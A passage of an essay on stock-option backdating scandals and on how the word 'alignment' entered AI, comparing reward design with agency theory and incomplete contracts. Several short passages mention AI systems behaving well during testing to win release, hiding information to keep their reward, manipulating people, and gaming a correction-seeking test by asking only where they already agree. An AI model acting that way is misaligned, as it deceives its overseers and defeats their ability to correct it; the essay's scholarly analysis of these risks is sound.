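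The SEC later alleged that for at least eleven years McGuire had picked favourable past dates, then signed documents that falsely gave them as the grant dates. UnitedHealth had to correct its accounts for 1994 to 2005 by $1.526 billion before tax. According to the SEC's *Former UnitedHealth Group CEO/Chairman Settles Stock Options Backdating Case for $468 Million* (2007), McGuire settled without admitting or denying the charges and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company. Only $7 million of the $468 million was a penalty, while about $448 million was incentive pay from 2003 to 2006 that he had to return under a law aimed at executives whose companies publish false accounts. UnitedHealth paid no penalty and faced no fraud charge because it had cooperated and taken steps to put things right. According to the SEC's *UnitedHealth Group Inc. and David J. Lubben* (2008), the company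 had recovered nearly $1.8 billion from current and former officers by the time it settled.

Backdating first led to criminal convictions at Brocade, a Silicon Valley technology company. In *United States v. Reyes*, Judge Schroeder (2009) describes how the chief executive, Gregory Reyes, and the head of human resources, Stephanie Jensen, took part in a scheme to reward employees with backdated options. Juries convicted both. The appeal court reversed Reyes's conviction because prosecutors had told the jury something they knew to be false or had strong reason to doubt. The court upheld Jensen's conviction but, as the ABA Journal reported, overturned her sentence. A second jury convicted Reyes on charges that included falsifying the company's records and lying to its auditors, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that verdict in *USA v. Gregory Reyes*.

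Analog Devices, a Massachusetts chip maker, faced much lighter penalties. In 2005 it reached a tentative settlement with the SEC over misdated options and options granted just before good news. The company agreed to pay $3 million, and its chief executive agreed to pay $1 million and give up some profits. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it did not correct its accounts.

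Most companies under suspicion never faced charges. Bickley and Shorter report that by November 2007 the SEC had brought civil cases against seven companies and 26 former executives, and the Department of Justice had made at least ten criminal filings. But in *The Economic Impact of Backdating of Executive Stock Options*, Narayanan, Schipani and Seyhun found that shareholders lost money on average when backdating at their company came to light.

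### Lucky directors

Directors are supposed to protect shareholders from such practices, but some of them also received suspiciously well-timed options. Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2010), in *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors*, call a grant "lucky" if its date had the lowest share price of the month. In a typical month of 21 trading days, roughly 5 per cent of grants should be lucky by chance. *Lucky Directors*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that 9 per cent of grants to outside directors between 1996 and 2005 were lucky. They estimated that deliberate timing produced about 800 of these grants, which benefited some 1,400 directors at 460 companies.

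The *Journal* had described one example at Brooks Automation, which in 2000 gave its chief executive 233,000 options at $39.75, dated on a day when the shares fell by more than 20 per cent. The next day they rose by more than 30 per cent. The two directors who oversaw his pay each received a special grant of 20,000 options at the same price. By the time of the directors' usual grant in July, the shares stood at $61.75, so the earlier date was worth $440,000 to each of them.

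A director who also receives options on a lucky date has a reason not to ask how the company chose it. Bebchuk and his colleagues also found that lucky grants were more common at companies without a majority of independent directors, which fits Bebchuk and Fried's argument that executives influence the boards that set their pay. Chief executives who received lucky grants tended to earn more from other sources, so companies do not seem to have used the favourable dates to make up for low pay.

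### Altering the reward instead of the measure

An option pays *P* − *K*, the share price minus the strike price. An executive who inflates profits to impress investors is trying to raise *P*, the measure of his performance. Backdating the grant lowers *K* without changing *P*. The Wells Fargo employees who opened false accounts gamed a measure but could not rewrite the bank's bonus formula, whereas McGuire, according to the SEC, changed the terms of the reward.

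Better measurement does not prevent backdating, because an executive gains from a false strike price even if the board filters luck out of the share price, as Holmström's result suggests it should. To prevent it, the board has to take control of the terms away from the executive or make them public before he can change them. Heron and Lie's estimate of manipulation falls to 0.9 per cent for grants made within a day of the previous grant's anniversary, probably because most of these companies had fixed the date in advance. Lie recommended that executives report every grant on the day they receive it.

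Backdating does not necessarily weaken the incentive from options an executive already holds. The *Journal* argued that it defeats the purpose of options because the executive starts with a gain. But if his strike price is $40 and the share price is $50, he still gains when the share price rises. He also loses if it falls to $45, unlike the holder of an honestly dated option. The shareholders' complaint is that they gave him $1 million without knowing it. Backdating does more harm to incentives when the executive expects it to continue. If he expects to choose next year's grant date with hindsight, he has less reason to mind a temporary fall in the share price, because it will give him a lower strike price to pick.

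Altering a reward can also distort a performance measure. UnitedHealth left out the cost of discounted options, so it reported higher earnings than it should have. The SEC alleged that McGuire received nearly $5 million in bonuses for reaching earnings targets that the company would have missed with correct accounts.

### Grants just before good news

Yermack's original explanation described a different practice, now called spring-loading. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 today, and tomorrow it will announce a contract that should raise the price to $60. If the board grants an executive 100,000 options today, he will be $1 million ahead tomorrow, just as if the board had backdated the grant to a day when the price was $10 lower. But here the grant date is accurate, and the strike price is the market price on that date. A board can also wait to grant options until bad news has lowered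 the price, which is known as bullet-dodging.

In 2006, lawyers disagreed about whether spring-loading was legal. In ordinary insider trading, one party knows something the other does not. Some argued that spring-loading is different because the board and the executive both know the news. Others replied that the shareholders are the real counterparty, since the options come at their expense and they don't know the news. The second argument seems stronger, because the board is supposed to act for the shareholders.

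Lie thought that spring-loading had been much less common or less successful than backdating, but warned that it might spread once backdating became harder. Later evidence suggests that some opportunistic timing continued for executives' grants but not for directors'. *Stock Option Grants*, a study of both groups, found that before the 2002 reform, shares did 6 per cent better than expected in the 30 days after grants to executives. The figure fell to 2.4 per cent after that reform and to 1.2 per cent after new disclosure rules in 2006.

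In November 2021, the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 120, which gives guidance on accounting for spring-loaded awards. A company that grants options while it holds important good news should consider whether using the current share price would undervalue them. In the example, it might value the options as if the shares already stood closer to $60, and so record a larger expense. The staff said that non-routine grants deserve particular scrutiny. But the guidance covers only the accounting and does not forbid the grant, so the executive can keep his strike price of $50.

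## How did the word "alignment" reach AI?

By 2006 business readers already understood the claim that options align interests. AI researchers then had no common name for the problem of getting a system to do what people want from it, but over the next dozen years many of them settled on "alignment".

AI researchers may have taken the word from economics, and one early paper used it for a problem openly borrowed from that field. But "align" is an ordinary verb, also used for wheels and margins, so finding it in both fields is weak evidence that one borrowed it from the other. A citation or testimony from someone who helped choose the name would be better evidence.

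### A car with a goldfish bowl

In an early paper, *User-Agent Value Alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) treated the user of an artificial agent as a principal. They described the principal–agent problem as "delegation in the absence of trust" and added a complication that economists had mostly left out. A shop owner and her manager both know what a customer is, but a machine with a few sensors may have no way to represent what its user cares about.

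Daniel Shapiro was well placed to make the connection. He has a doctorate in management science from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT, according to *Daniel Shapiro*, a profile by the research centre SERC. The symposium where the paper appeared drew on many fields. AAAI's contents page for it, *Safe Learning Agents*, also lists papers on driver assistance, safe learning in primates and the "social pathologies" of adaptive programs.

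A year later, Shapiro and Melinda Gervasio explained the method again in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, which describes a program that learned to drive on a simulated freeway. Its designers gave it a reward function, a rule that scores a system's behaviour. By changing only this rule, they got four kinds of driver from the same program. The "safe driver" lost reward when other cars came too close, and the "reckless driver" gained reward from near misses. The "goldfish driver", which carried an imaginary fishbowl, lost reward whenever it changed speed or lane.

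Suppose a passenger really has such a bowl on her lap and would pay $50 to avoid a spill. The car cannot sense the water, but it can sense how sharply it turns. A sharp lane change would save three minutes, worth $6 to her, but would spill the water one time in five. A gentle one would save only a minute, worth $2, but would spill the water one time in a hundred. On average, the sharp lane change leaves her $4 worse off and the gentle one leaves her $1.50 better off. If the designers score the two at −4 and 1.5, the car will choose the gentle one, although nothing in its program refers to water.

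This works only under a condition that Shapiro calls structural value alignment. The agent must not be able to affect the user's welfare except through features that also count in its own reward. Let *a* be the car's action, *x* the features that its reward depends on, and *y* whatever the passenger cares about, which is worth *U*(*y*) to her. The condition is that once *x* is fixed, *a* makes no further difference to the chances of *y*. The designers then set the reward for each *x* to the passenger's average welfare in that situation:

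*R*(*x*) = *E*[*U*(*y*) | *x*].

Averaging over the situations that an action might lead to gives

*E*[*R*(*x*) | *a*] = *E*[*U*(*y*) | *a*],

so the action with the highest expected reward is also the best one for the passenger. Shapiro calls this result functional value alignment. If hard braking could also spill the water but did not count in the car's reward, the second equation would fail and the car might brake too hard.

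The designers could fix this by adding braking to *x*. Shapiro and Shachter could prove that the condition is always achievable because *x* can, in the extreme case, include everything the agent does and observes. The proof is less useful in practice because someone has to work out what each possible *x* is worth to the user. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that this task "can become quite large" without good substitutes for what the user cares about.

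The result resembles the Groves scheme, except that Groves's payments had to outweigh the managers' own aims, while the car has no aims until its designers write the reward function. Shapiro and Shachter wrote of "incentives", but their method does not pay the agent for effort or compensate it for risk. They took the statement of the problem from economics and solved it by giving the agent the right objective, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

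### Who read the 2002 paper?

Very few researchers cited the paper, which had about 18 citations some two decades after publication. *Asimov's Laws* (Gordon-Spears, 2003), which is about keeping autonomous systems under control, lists it among fifteen references. Three of the others come from the same symposium, so this citation shows only that a small circle with similar interests knew of the paper.

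The phrase "value alignment" is distinctive, and the people who named the field in 2014 could have seen it used earlier, but nobody has produced a citation or a recollection to show that they did. They could also easily have arrived at it independently. Computer scientists already spoke of "value functions", which estimate how much reward a system can expect, and there are not many verbs for making a machine's values match a person's.

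### Economics among computer programs

Economics had also reached AI earlier, through research on groups of programs. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin used game theory to design rules for negotiation between programs that serve different owners. In one of their standard examples, delivery agents can shorten their routes by exchanging letters, and an agent may gain by hiding a letter or inventing one.

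Rosenschein and Zlotkin classified problems by which lies could benefit the liar, and looked for rules under which no lie would. Suppose two delivery programs each have letters for both ends of a town. The round trip is 20 kilometres to the near end and 40 to the far end, so they agree to take one end each and toss a coin for the near one. Each travels 30 kilometres on average. If one program falsely claims to have a registered letter for the near end, which it must deliver in person, the sensible arrangement sends it there every time, and the lie saves it 10 kilometres on average.

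This is mechanism design in Hurwicz's sense, with programs in place of traders. AI researchers clearly learned from economics here, but the relationship differs from the one in Shapiro and Shachter's title. Each program in *Rules of Encounter* is supposed to serve its owner faithfully, and a program that lies to get a shorter route is doing just that. The rules keep the programs from exploiting one another, but they don't help an owner whose program pursues the wrong thing.

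Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center came closer to the later use of the word. They studied large collections of programs that each learn from their own reward, and asked what rewards would make the whole system perform well. Their technical term for a suitable reward was "factored", though they also described such rewards as aligned with the system's goal. One application was routing traffic through a computer network.

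Suppose ten programs each have to send a message over one of two links. The slow link always takes 12 milliseconds. The fast link takes as many milliseconds as there are messages on it, so it takes 10 if all ten programs use it. If each program's reward depends only on its own delay, all ten choose the fast link and the delays add up to 100 milliseconds. The total would be lowest if six used the fast link and four used the slow one, since 6 × 6 + 4 × 12 = 84.

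Wolpert and Tumer solved this by scoring each program by the difference it makes to the total. A sixth program on the fast link adds 11 milliseconds, 6 for itself and 1 for each of the other five, which is less than the 12 it would add on the slow link. A seventh would add 13, so it does better on the slow link. The programs therefore settle into the best arrangement.

The calculation is essentially the one Clarke used to charge each person for the difference that her report made to everyone else. Wolpert and Tumer also used it to help the programs learn faster. Giving every program the same reward, based on the total delay, would have been just as well aligned. But in a network with thousands of programs, hardly any of the variation in the total would come from one program's choice, so each program would learn very slowly. Subtracting what the total would have been without that program removes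 most of the noise, much as comparing a company with its rivals removes industry-wide luck from a manager's pay.

As with the car, the designers wrote the rewards, and the programs had no interests of their own that the rewards needed to outweigh. By about 2000, AI researchers had ideas from mechanism design and sometimes used the word "aligned". Yet this research is an unlikely source for the later field's name, because Wolpert and Tumer took the system's goal as given, while the people who encountered the word in 2014 were worried about choosing that goal.

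### The autumn of 2014

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the economists' concept of a principal–agent problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that might greatly exceed human intelligence. He described two such problems. The first is between a sponsor and the researchers it pays to build such a machine, who may pursue their own ends. Bostrom thought ordinary management methods could deal with much of this. The second is between the project and the machine. He thought it would need new methods, partly because a sufficiently capable machine might behave well during testing in order to be released.

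Bostrom distinguished between methods that put a machine in circumstances where it benefits from serving its makers and methods that select its motivations. The shop owner faced the same choice between offering her manager a share of the profit and finding one who cared about the shop. This is a documented use of agency theory in a very widely read book, but Bostrom called the second agency problem "the control problem".

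Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used the phrase "value alignment problem" in an essay published that November. He warned that the goals people gave a machine might not be "perfectly aligned" with the values of the human race. The 2017 post *the value alignment problems problem*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that other AI researchers, when pressed, usually meant the user's values instead. It adds that an economist would call "value" in this sense a preference.

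Russell's own account of the problem starts outside economics. His slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* illustrate "value misalignment" with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. They also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people use a machine they cannot easily interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. The slides list economics, along with AI and statistics, among the fields that assume somebody else has already specified what to maximize. The agency models fit that description. In Holmström's formulas the owners want profit, and whether they ought to is outside the model. The slides are later than the essay, so they don't prove what Russell had in mind in 2014, but they suggest that he saw economics as sharing AI's problem rather than as a source of the solution.

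In the same months, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organization in Berkeley, was writing a research agenda. It had previously called its subject "Friendly AI". The finished agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The title resembles the language of a proxy statement, but the agenda uses "aligned" for any smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The open problems it lists come mainly from logic, probability and decision theory, and it does not discuss pay.

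### Who suggested the name?

The people involved remember the term's origin differently. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Another person, who later hosted Russell at an event, asked him about it and reported that he said he had not coined the name. A third recalled hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, say that the name came from Russell's "value alignment problem". Someone also recalled Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field.

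Bensinger's memory and Russell's denial could both be right if Russell recommended a word that he had heard from somebody else. The conflict may also be smaller than it seems because the reported question was about the name of "the problem", which might have meant "value alignment", "AI alignment" or something broader.

Dated drafts are more reliable than memories, and Bensinger found that MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared in the same few weeks, which fits Bensinger's account that Russell suggested the term, but would also fit if MIRI had influenced Russell. Before the switch, MIRI's writers had already described a system as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". They were using the verb in its ordinary sense, and may not have needed anyone to suggest it.

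Bensinger also explained why MIRI dropped the word "value". Its researchers did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. He also found the longer phrase confusing, because it can suggest that people and machines each have values that somebody has to bring together. That is nearly the situation in agency theory, where the owner and the manager each start with their own aims. So at least one person close to the choice of name saw the economic reading as a misunderstanding to avoid.

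The shorter name spread from there. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, wrote a blog called *AI Control* in 2016 and had renamed it *AI Alignment* by 2018. In April 2018 Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment, and a website called the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out. Companies including OpenAI and DeepMind also adopted the word. Most people who now use it probably learned it from this group, directly or indirectly, whatever its members had read. Russell himself later preferred other names, including "provably beneficial AI" and "the control problem", which Bostrom also preferred.

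### The rocket

The fullest early explanation of the word comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. Its entry *AI alignment* says the term is meant to convey the idea of pointing an AI in a direction, just as a rocket, once built, still has to be pointed somewhere. The entry objects to "control problem" because the phrase sounds adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. It also objects to "AI safety" because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

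This image has little in common with agency theory, which depends on a conflict of interests. A manager who slashes prices to earn a commission profits from doing so, while a rocket gains nothing by missing its target. Of the names that Arbital considers, "control problem" suits the economics better, but Arbital rejects it for the same feature that makes it suitable.

Still, an explanation written after the event may not describe how people chose the word. Revisions of the Arbital page, preserved on the discussion site LessWrong, show that it once called the field "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory", and the sentence crediting Russell with coining "value alignment problem" seems to be a later addition. The page is therefore good evidence of how MIRI's circle understood "alignment" once they were using it, but weaker evidence of where they got it.

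### Kerr, Jensen and Meckling in a robotics paper

Two years after the naming, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a Berkeley group that included Russell, connected the new field to economics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They state that value alignment problems "are not intrinsic to artificial agents". They cite Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B, then Jensen and Meckling's paper on the founder who sells part of his company, and explain that economists call this the principal–agent problem.

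They also think the comparison has a limit. In economics, misalignment arises because people who work for others have desires of their own. In AI, they argue, it "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". If designers could state the correct reward function, they could simply program it into the machine. The shop owner can't program her manager, who will still prefer to work less even if she tells him precisely what she wants.

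The paper's model follows from this view. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. In one example, they make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

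Suppose the robot initially considers every value of *θ* equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. Paperclips are worth slightly more than staples, so a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that *θ* is above a half and make 90 paperclips, adding 46.8 for a total of 47.84. But if the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two are almost equally valuable, it will make 50 of each. The human's own items are then worth only 1, but the total is 51. Making one of each gives a higher total whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

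The human gives up 0.04 to teach the robot something worth more than 3. She never has to persuade it to act on what it learns, because they share the same reward. This makes them a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Groves needed payments to make his managers act like a team, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human and robot are one from the start.

Their paper therefore cites agency theory but leaves out one of its two essential conditions, the conflict of interests. This is reasonable if designers can give a machine any objective they can write down. But the word "entirely" is too strong, because the machine may not pursue the reward function its designers supply. A system that learns by trial and error might pick up some other goal that happened to earn a high reward during training, and knowing the right reward function would then not be enough.

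Shapiro and Shachter had also treated the problem as one of communication between a user and a machine that cannot represent what she wants. The discussion of related work in the 2016 paper, which Russell co-wrote, has a paragraph on principal–agent models but does not mention their paper, although it was directly relevant. This counts somewhat against the idea that Russell took the phrase from them, but he may have read their paper and forgotten it.

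Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention mechanism design only in passing. They suggest that a future version of their game could have a robot serve several people with competing objectives, which would be "akin to mechanism design".

### Descent, coincidence or a later connection?

Researchers have strengthened the connection since 2016. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts in 2019. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson proposed using economists' models to judge how plausible various AI disasters are. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Levinstein (2025) asks when a principal should delegate to an AI system whose values differ somewhat from hers, given how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. LaCroix (2026) uses the principal–agent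 framework in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* to argue that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this.

All of these authors turned to the economics after AI alignment already had its name. Their work shows that AI researchers have linked the two subjects, but it doesn't explain where the word came from. A reader who met the field through such papers could easily, and wrongly, assume that it began as a branch of agency theory.

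The evidence that the word "alignment" came to AI from economics is weak. Shapiro and Shachter's paper is the only known work before 2014 that both uses the phrase "value alignment" and presents the problem as one of principals and agents, and its influence can be traced through only a few citations. Bostrom used the economic concept but preferred another term. The surviving explanations from Russell and MIRI, who did use the word, refer to Midas, Wiener and rockets.

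Technical terms also tend to keep their definitions when they move between fields, but "alignment" did not. An economist can check whether a mechanism is incentive compatible by testing an inequality. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that the definitions, where papers gave one, were diverse and often shallow. That would be surprising if AI researchers had borrowed an exact concept from economics, but not if they had started from an everyday verb.

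Independent use is therefore the best explanation of the name, though a weaker kind of influence is harder to exclude. By 2014 companies had been telling shareholders for some twenty years that pay aligned interests, and anyone who read the business pages would have seen the phrase. Soares and Fallenstein may have put "aligning" and "interests" together in their title because the combination already sounded familiar, without thinking of executives or stock options. Dated drafts can't settle this because they can only show when MIRI changed its wording.

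## What has AI research borrowed from the economics of incentives?

Like people who draft contracts, AI designers cannot write down in advance everything they want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward function is like a contract with gaps. Hadfield-Menell was one of the Berkeley researchers who had cited Jensen and Meckling in 2016. The paper appeared at a conference the following year, in 2019, and most later work on the subject cites it.

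### Peas, hurricanes and reward functions

An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and almost nobody has ever written one. For example, if a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

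A reward function can be incomplete in the same way as a contract, because its scores may be right only for the situations its designers thought about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons economists and lawyers give for incomplete contracts with reasons why reward functions go wrong.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything that might happen | The designers can't either, so the system has side effects they did not foresee |
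| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court could not verify something important, or nobody can describe it clearly | No known technique can teach the system something important |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward when they know more |
| The parties leave a gap for a court to fill | The designers leave a gap for a third party to fill |
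| One party keeps quiet to protect what it knows | The designers hide information from the system to help it learn, or the system hides information to keep its present reward |

The last pair is the loosest match, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit, because machines do not negotiate their reward functions. The other pairs support their main conclusion, that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

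### Does a machine need incentives?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede, as the 2016 Berkeley paper had stressed, that employees have their own aims, whereas a designer sets a machine's aims. A machine would therefore seem to need no incentives.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine's goal comes from the reward function its designer wrote, not the one the designer had in mind. A system trained on a reward that differs from what people want scores well by doing things they don't want. The researchers call any such system "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that could rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people.

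"Strategic" overstates what the agent does in the weak case. A thermostat next to an oven will leave the rest of the house cold, but it isn't playing a game against the household. Still, many economic results require only that the agent choose whatever earns it the most reward, and these carry over to AI. Others depend on the agent having to be willing to take the job. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, for example, owners limit a manager's share of the profit because they have to compensate him for bearing risk. A machine needs no such compensation, so the trade-off between incentives and risk, which took up much of agency theory, disappears. But rewarding one task can still harm another that nobody measures, as with the banker on commission, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. If designers can reward speed precisely but courtesy to other drivers only unreliably,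 they may have to reward speed less than they could.

### Ownership, authority and signals

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow from Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, who showed in the 1980s how ownership can make up for gaps in a contract. Somebody has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The asset should belong to the party whose decisions affect its value most, so sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent.

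For an AI system, this would mean a reward that reflects the final results of an activity instead of one narrow task. Google's photo-labelling software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which offended widely shared values and probably hurt the company in many ways that a measure of labelling accuracy would miss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a program that labels photographs on a social network should also gain or lose reward with the network's size, advertising revenue, hiring success and press coverage. This is close to paying an executive in stock, and it has a similar limit, since revenue measures the company's gains, not its users'. A true sale of the firm would require the full human utility function, which the designers could not write down.

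The suggestions for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. One comes from a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an employee puts less effort into learning about a decision if an informed boss may overrule him. Suppose he will do the research only if he expects to gain more than 3 from it, and a decision that goes his way is worth 10 to him. If the boss will overrule him 80 per cent of the time, he expects to gain only 2, so he doesn't do the research. A boss who stays ignorant, and so cannot easily overrule him, may get better research. People who oversee an AI system might face the same choice between knowing enough to correct it and leaving it an incentive to learn.

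Another suggestion draws on Michael Spence's model of education, in which a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing. Suppose an employer pays graduates $40,000 more, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing $30,000 for able people and $50,000 for less able people. Only the able will study, so the degree identifies them. Similarly, a badly aligned system loses more from human correction than a well aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask for correction might reveal how well aligned it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a clever system could defeat a simple version of this test by asking often, but only about choices where it already agrees with people.

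### The vase

Their central proposal comes from contract law. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each box it carries across a room and loses 1 point for the time a detour takes. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though her contract wouldn't mention vases either.

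She does so because her contract includes implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might lose her job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Courts and customs fill the gaps in ways that both parties can predict, which is why people are willing to sign incomplete contracts.

A rule against breaking vases would not be enough, because nobody will care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what the people around them would condemn, and to count that as a loss. Suppose the robot loses 30 points for an action that people would condemn. If it estimates a 90 per cent chance that they would condemn breaking the vase, the expected loss is 27 points, so it takes the detour. If an emergency lowers the chance to 2 per cent, the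 expected loss is 0.6 points and the robot goes straight ahead. The loss has to depend on what people would condemn if they knew, because otherwise the robot could avoid the loss by hiding the pieces.

Fines and lost reputation are hard to apply to a machine, so the proposal relies on an equivalent of guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. The idea draws more on law and psychology than on the theory of pay. It is more like training a shop manager to care about the shop than giving him a share of the profit.

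Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, found a similar device in the law of agency, which gives an agent "implied authority" to do what she reasonably thinks the task requires. Suppose her principal tells her to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. She may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable, but if she spends $150 she may owe the extra $50. Riedl and Desai think training has made language models better at filling in what a user leaves unsaid. But an AI agent may still misjudge what is reasonable, as when one shopping program paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The law can't deter software with fines or prison, as it can a human agent who exceeds her authority.

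### How much would an AI agent keep?

An agency rent is the surplus an agent keeps because the principal can't see everything. Suppose a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 per cent of the time if he coasts, and he would want $10,000 for the trouble of working hard. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds. A bonus of *B* for success makes hard work worthwhile if

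0.8*B* − 10,000 ≥ 0.4*B*,

so *B* must be at least $25,000. The manager then expects $20,000, twice what he needs for his trouble. In the earlier models, the owners could take back such a surplus by lowering his fixed wage. If he has no savings, they can't charge him $10,000 for the job, so he keeps it as a rent.

The economist Robin Hanson brought this idea into a debate about AI risk. Paul Christiano had described a future in which people delegate more and more to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and in which some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson took this to mean that agency failures would grow large enough to leave people far worse off than before. He said that economists have a large literature on agency, and that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different from the cases in it should bear the burden of argument.

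Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined that literature in 2020 and consulted several economists. They concluded that it neither supports Christiano's scenario nor counts against it. Christiano told them he did not expect unusually high rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and then use them to gain power, and the models measure what an agent earns but not how it uses those earnings. For example, if a manager buys a gun with his bonus and shoots the owner, the owner's loss isn't an agency rent.

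The models are even less informative about the accidents that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a system does something disastrous that its makers never imagined. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out this danger. The models also usually assume that courts enforce contracts, and the agent is rarely cleverer than the principal. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.

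Hanson disagreed, replying that ordinary employers also fail to foresee what their employees might do, so if the models left out something important about this, economists would have good reason to add it. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that little can be learned from such models because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

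Hanson is right that simple models can be useful, but the dispute is mostly about whether a system will have disastrous options that its makers overlook, and we cannot settle that with a model that takes those options as given. Carlier and Davidson were more hopeful about using new models to estimate rents. They expected rents to rise with harder tasks and weaker monitoring, and to fall with competition between easily copied systems. But competition would not lower the rent in the example above. A rival who offered to work for a bonus of $20,000 would expect $6,000 from hard work and $8,000 from coasting, so the owner would know he would coast.

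### Aligned for whom?

LaCroix uses the principal–agent problem to define value alignment. On this definition, a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from the person's or one of them lacks information that the other has. LaCroix then sorts these problems along three "axes": objectives, information and principals.

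Software that predicts crime illustrates the first axis. The police want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled. It sends more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The second axis covers problems of information, which arise when people cannot check what a system has done, see how it works or judge its abilities before they use it. The third covers conflicts among people, since a system may serve the company that sells it and harm the people it affects.

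LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep negotiating whose interests a system serves. The 2026 paper adds a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because it has one precise goal that few people dispute.

LaCroix's definition is looser than the economics behind it, because it requires only a conflict of interests or hidden information, whereas the Royal Swedish Academy's account of an agency problem requires both. If people share a goal but know different things, they have the team problem that Marschak and Radner studied. If designers could foresee everything that a wrong objective would lead to, they could correct it before using the system.

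*Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026) reviews LaCroix's 2025 textbook, which sets out the same three axes. Nyrup accepts the first because it replaces vague talk about a machine's values with a concrete question, whether a stand-in tracks the real goal. He doubts the second. In economics the agent usually knows more than the principal about the agent's conduct, but an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour or may be unable to use it as a person would. This objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a good contract gets a manager to act on what he knows but can't draw out knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

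Nyrup also thinks LaCroix stretches the third axis too far by including people who never delegated anything. If a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for computer chips, part of the injustice is that she had no say in the matter. He would use the name "value alignment problem" only for the first axis.

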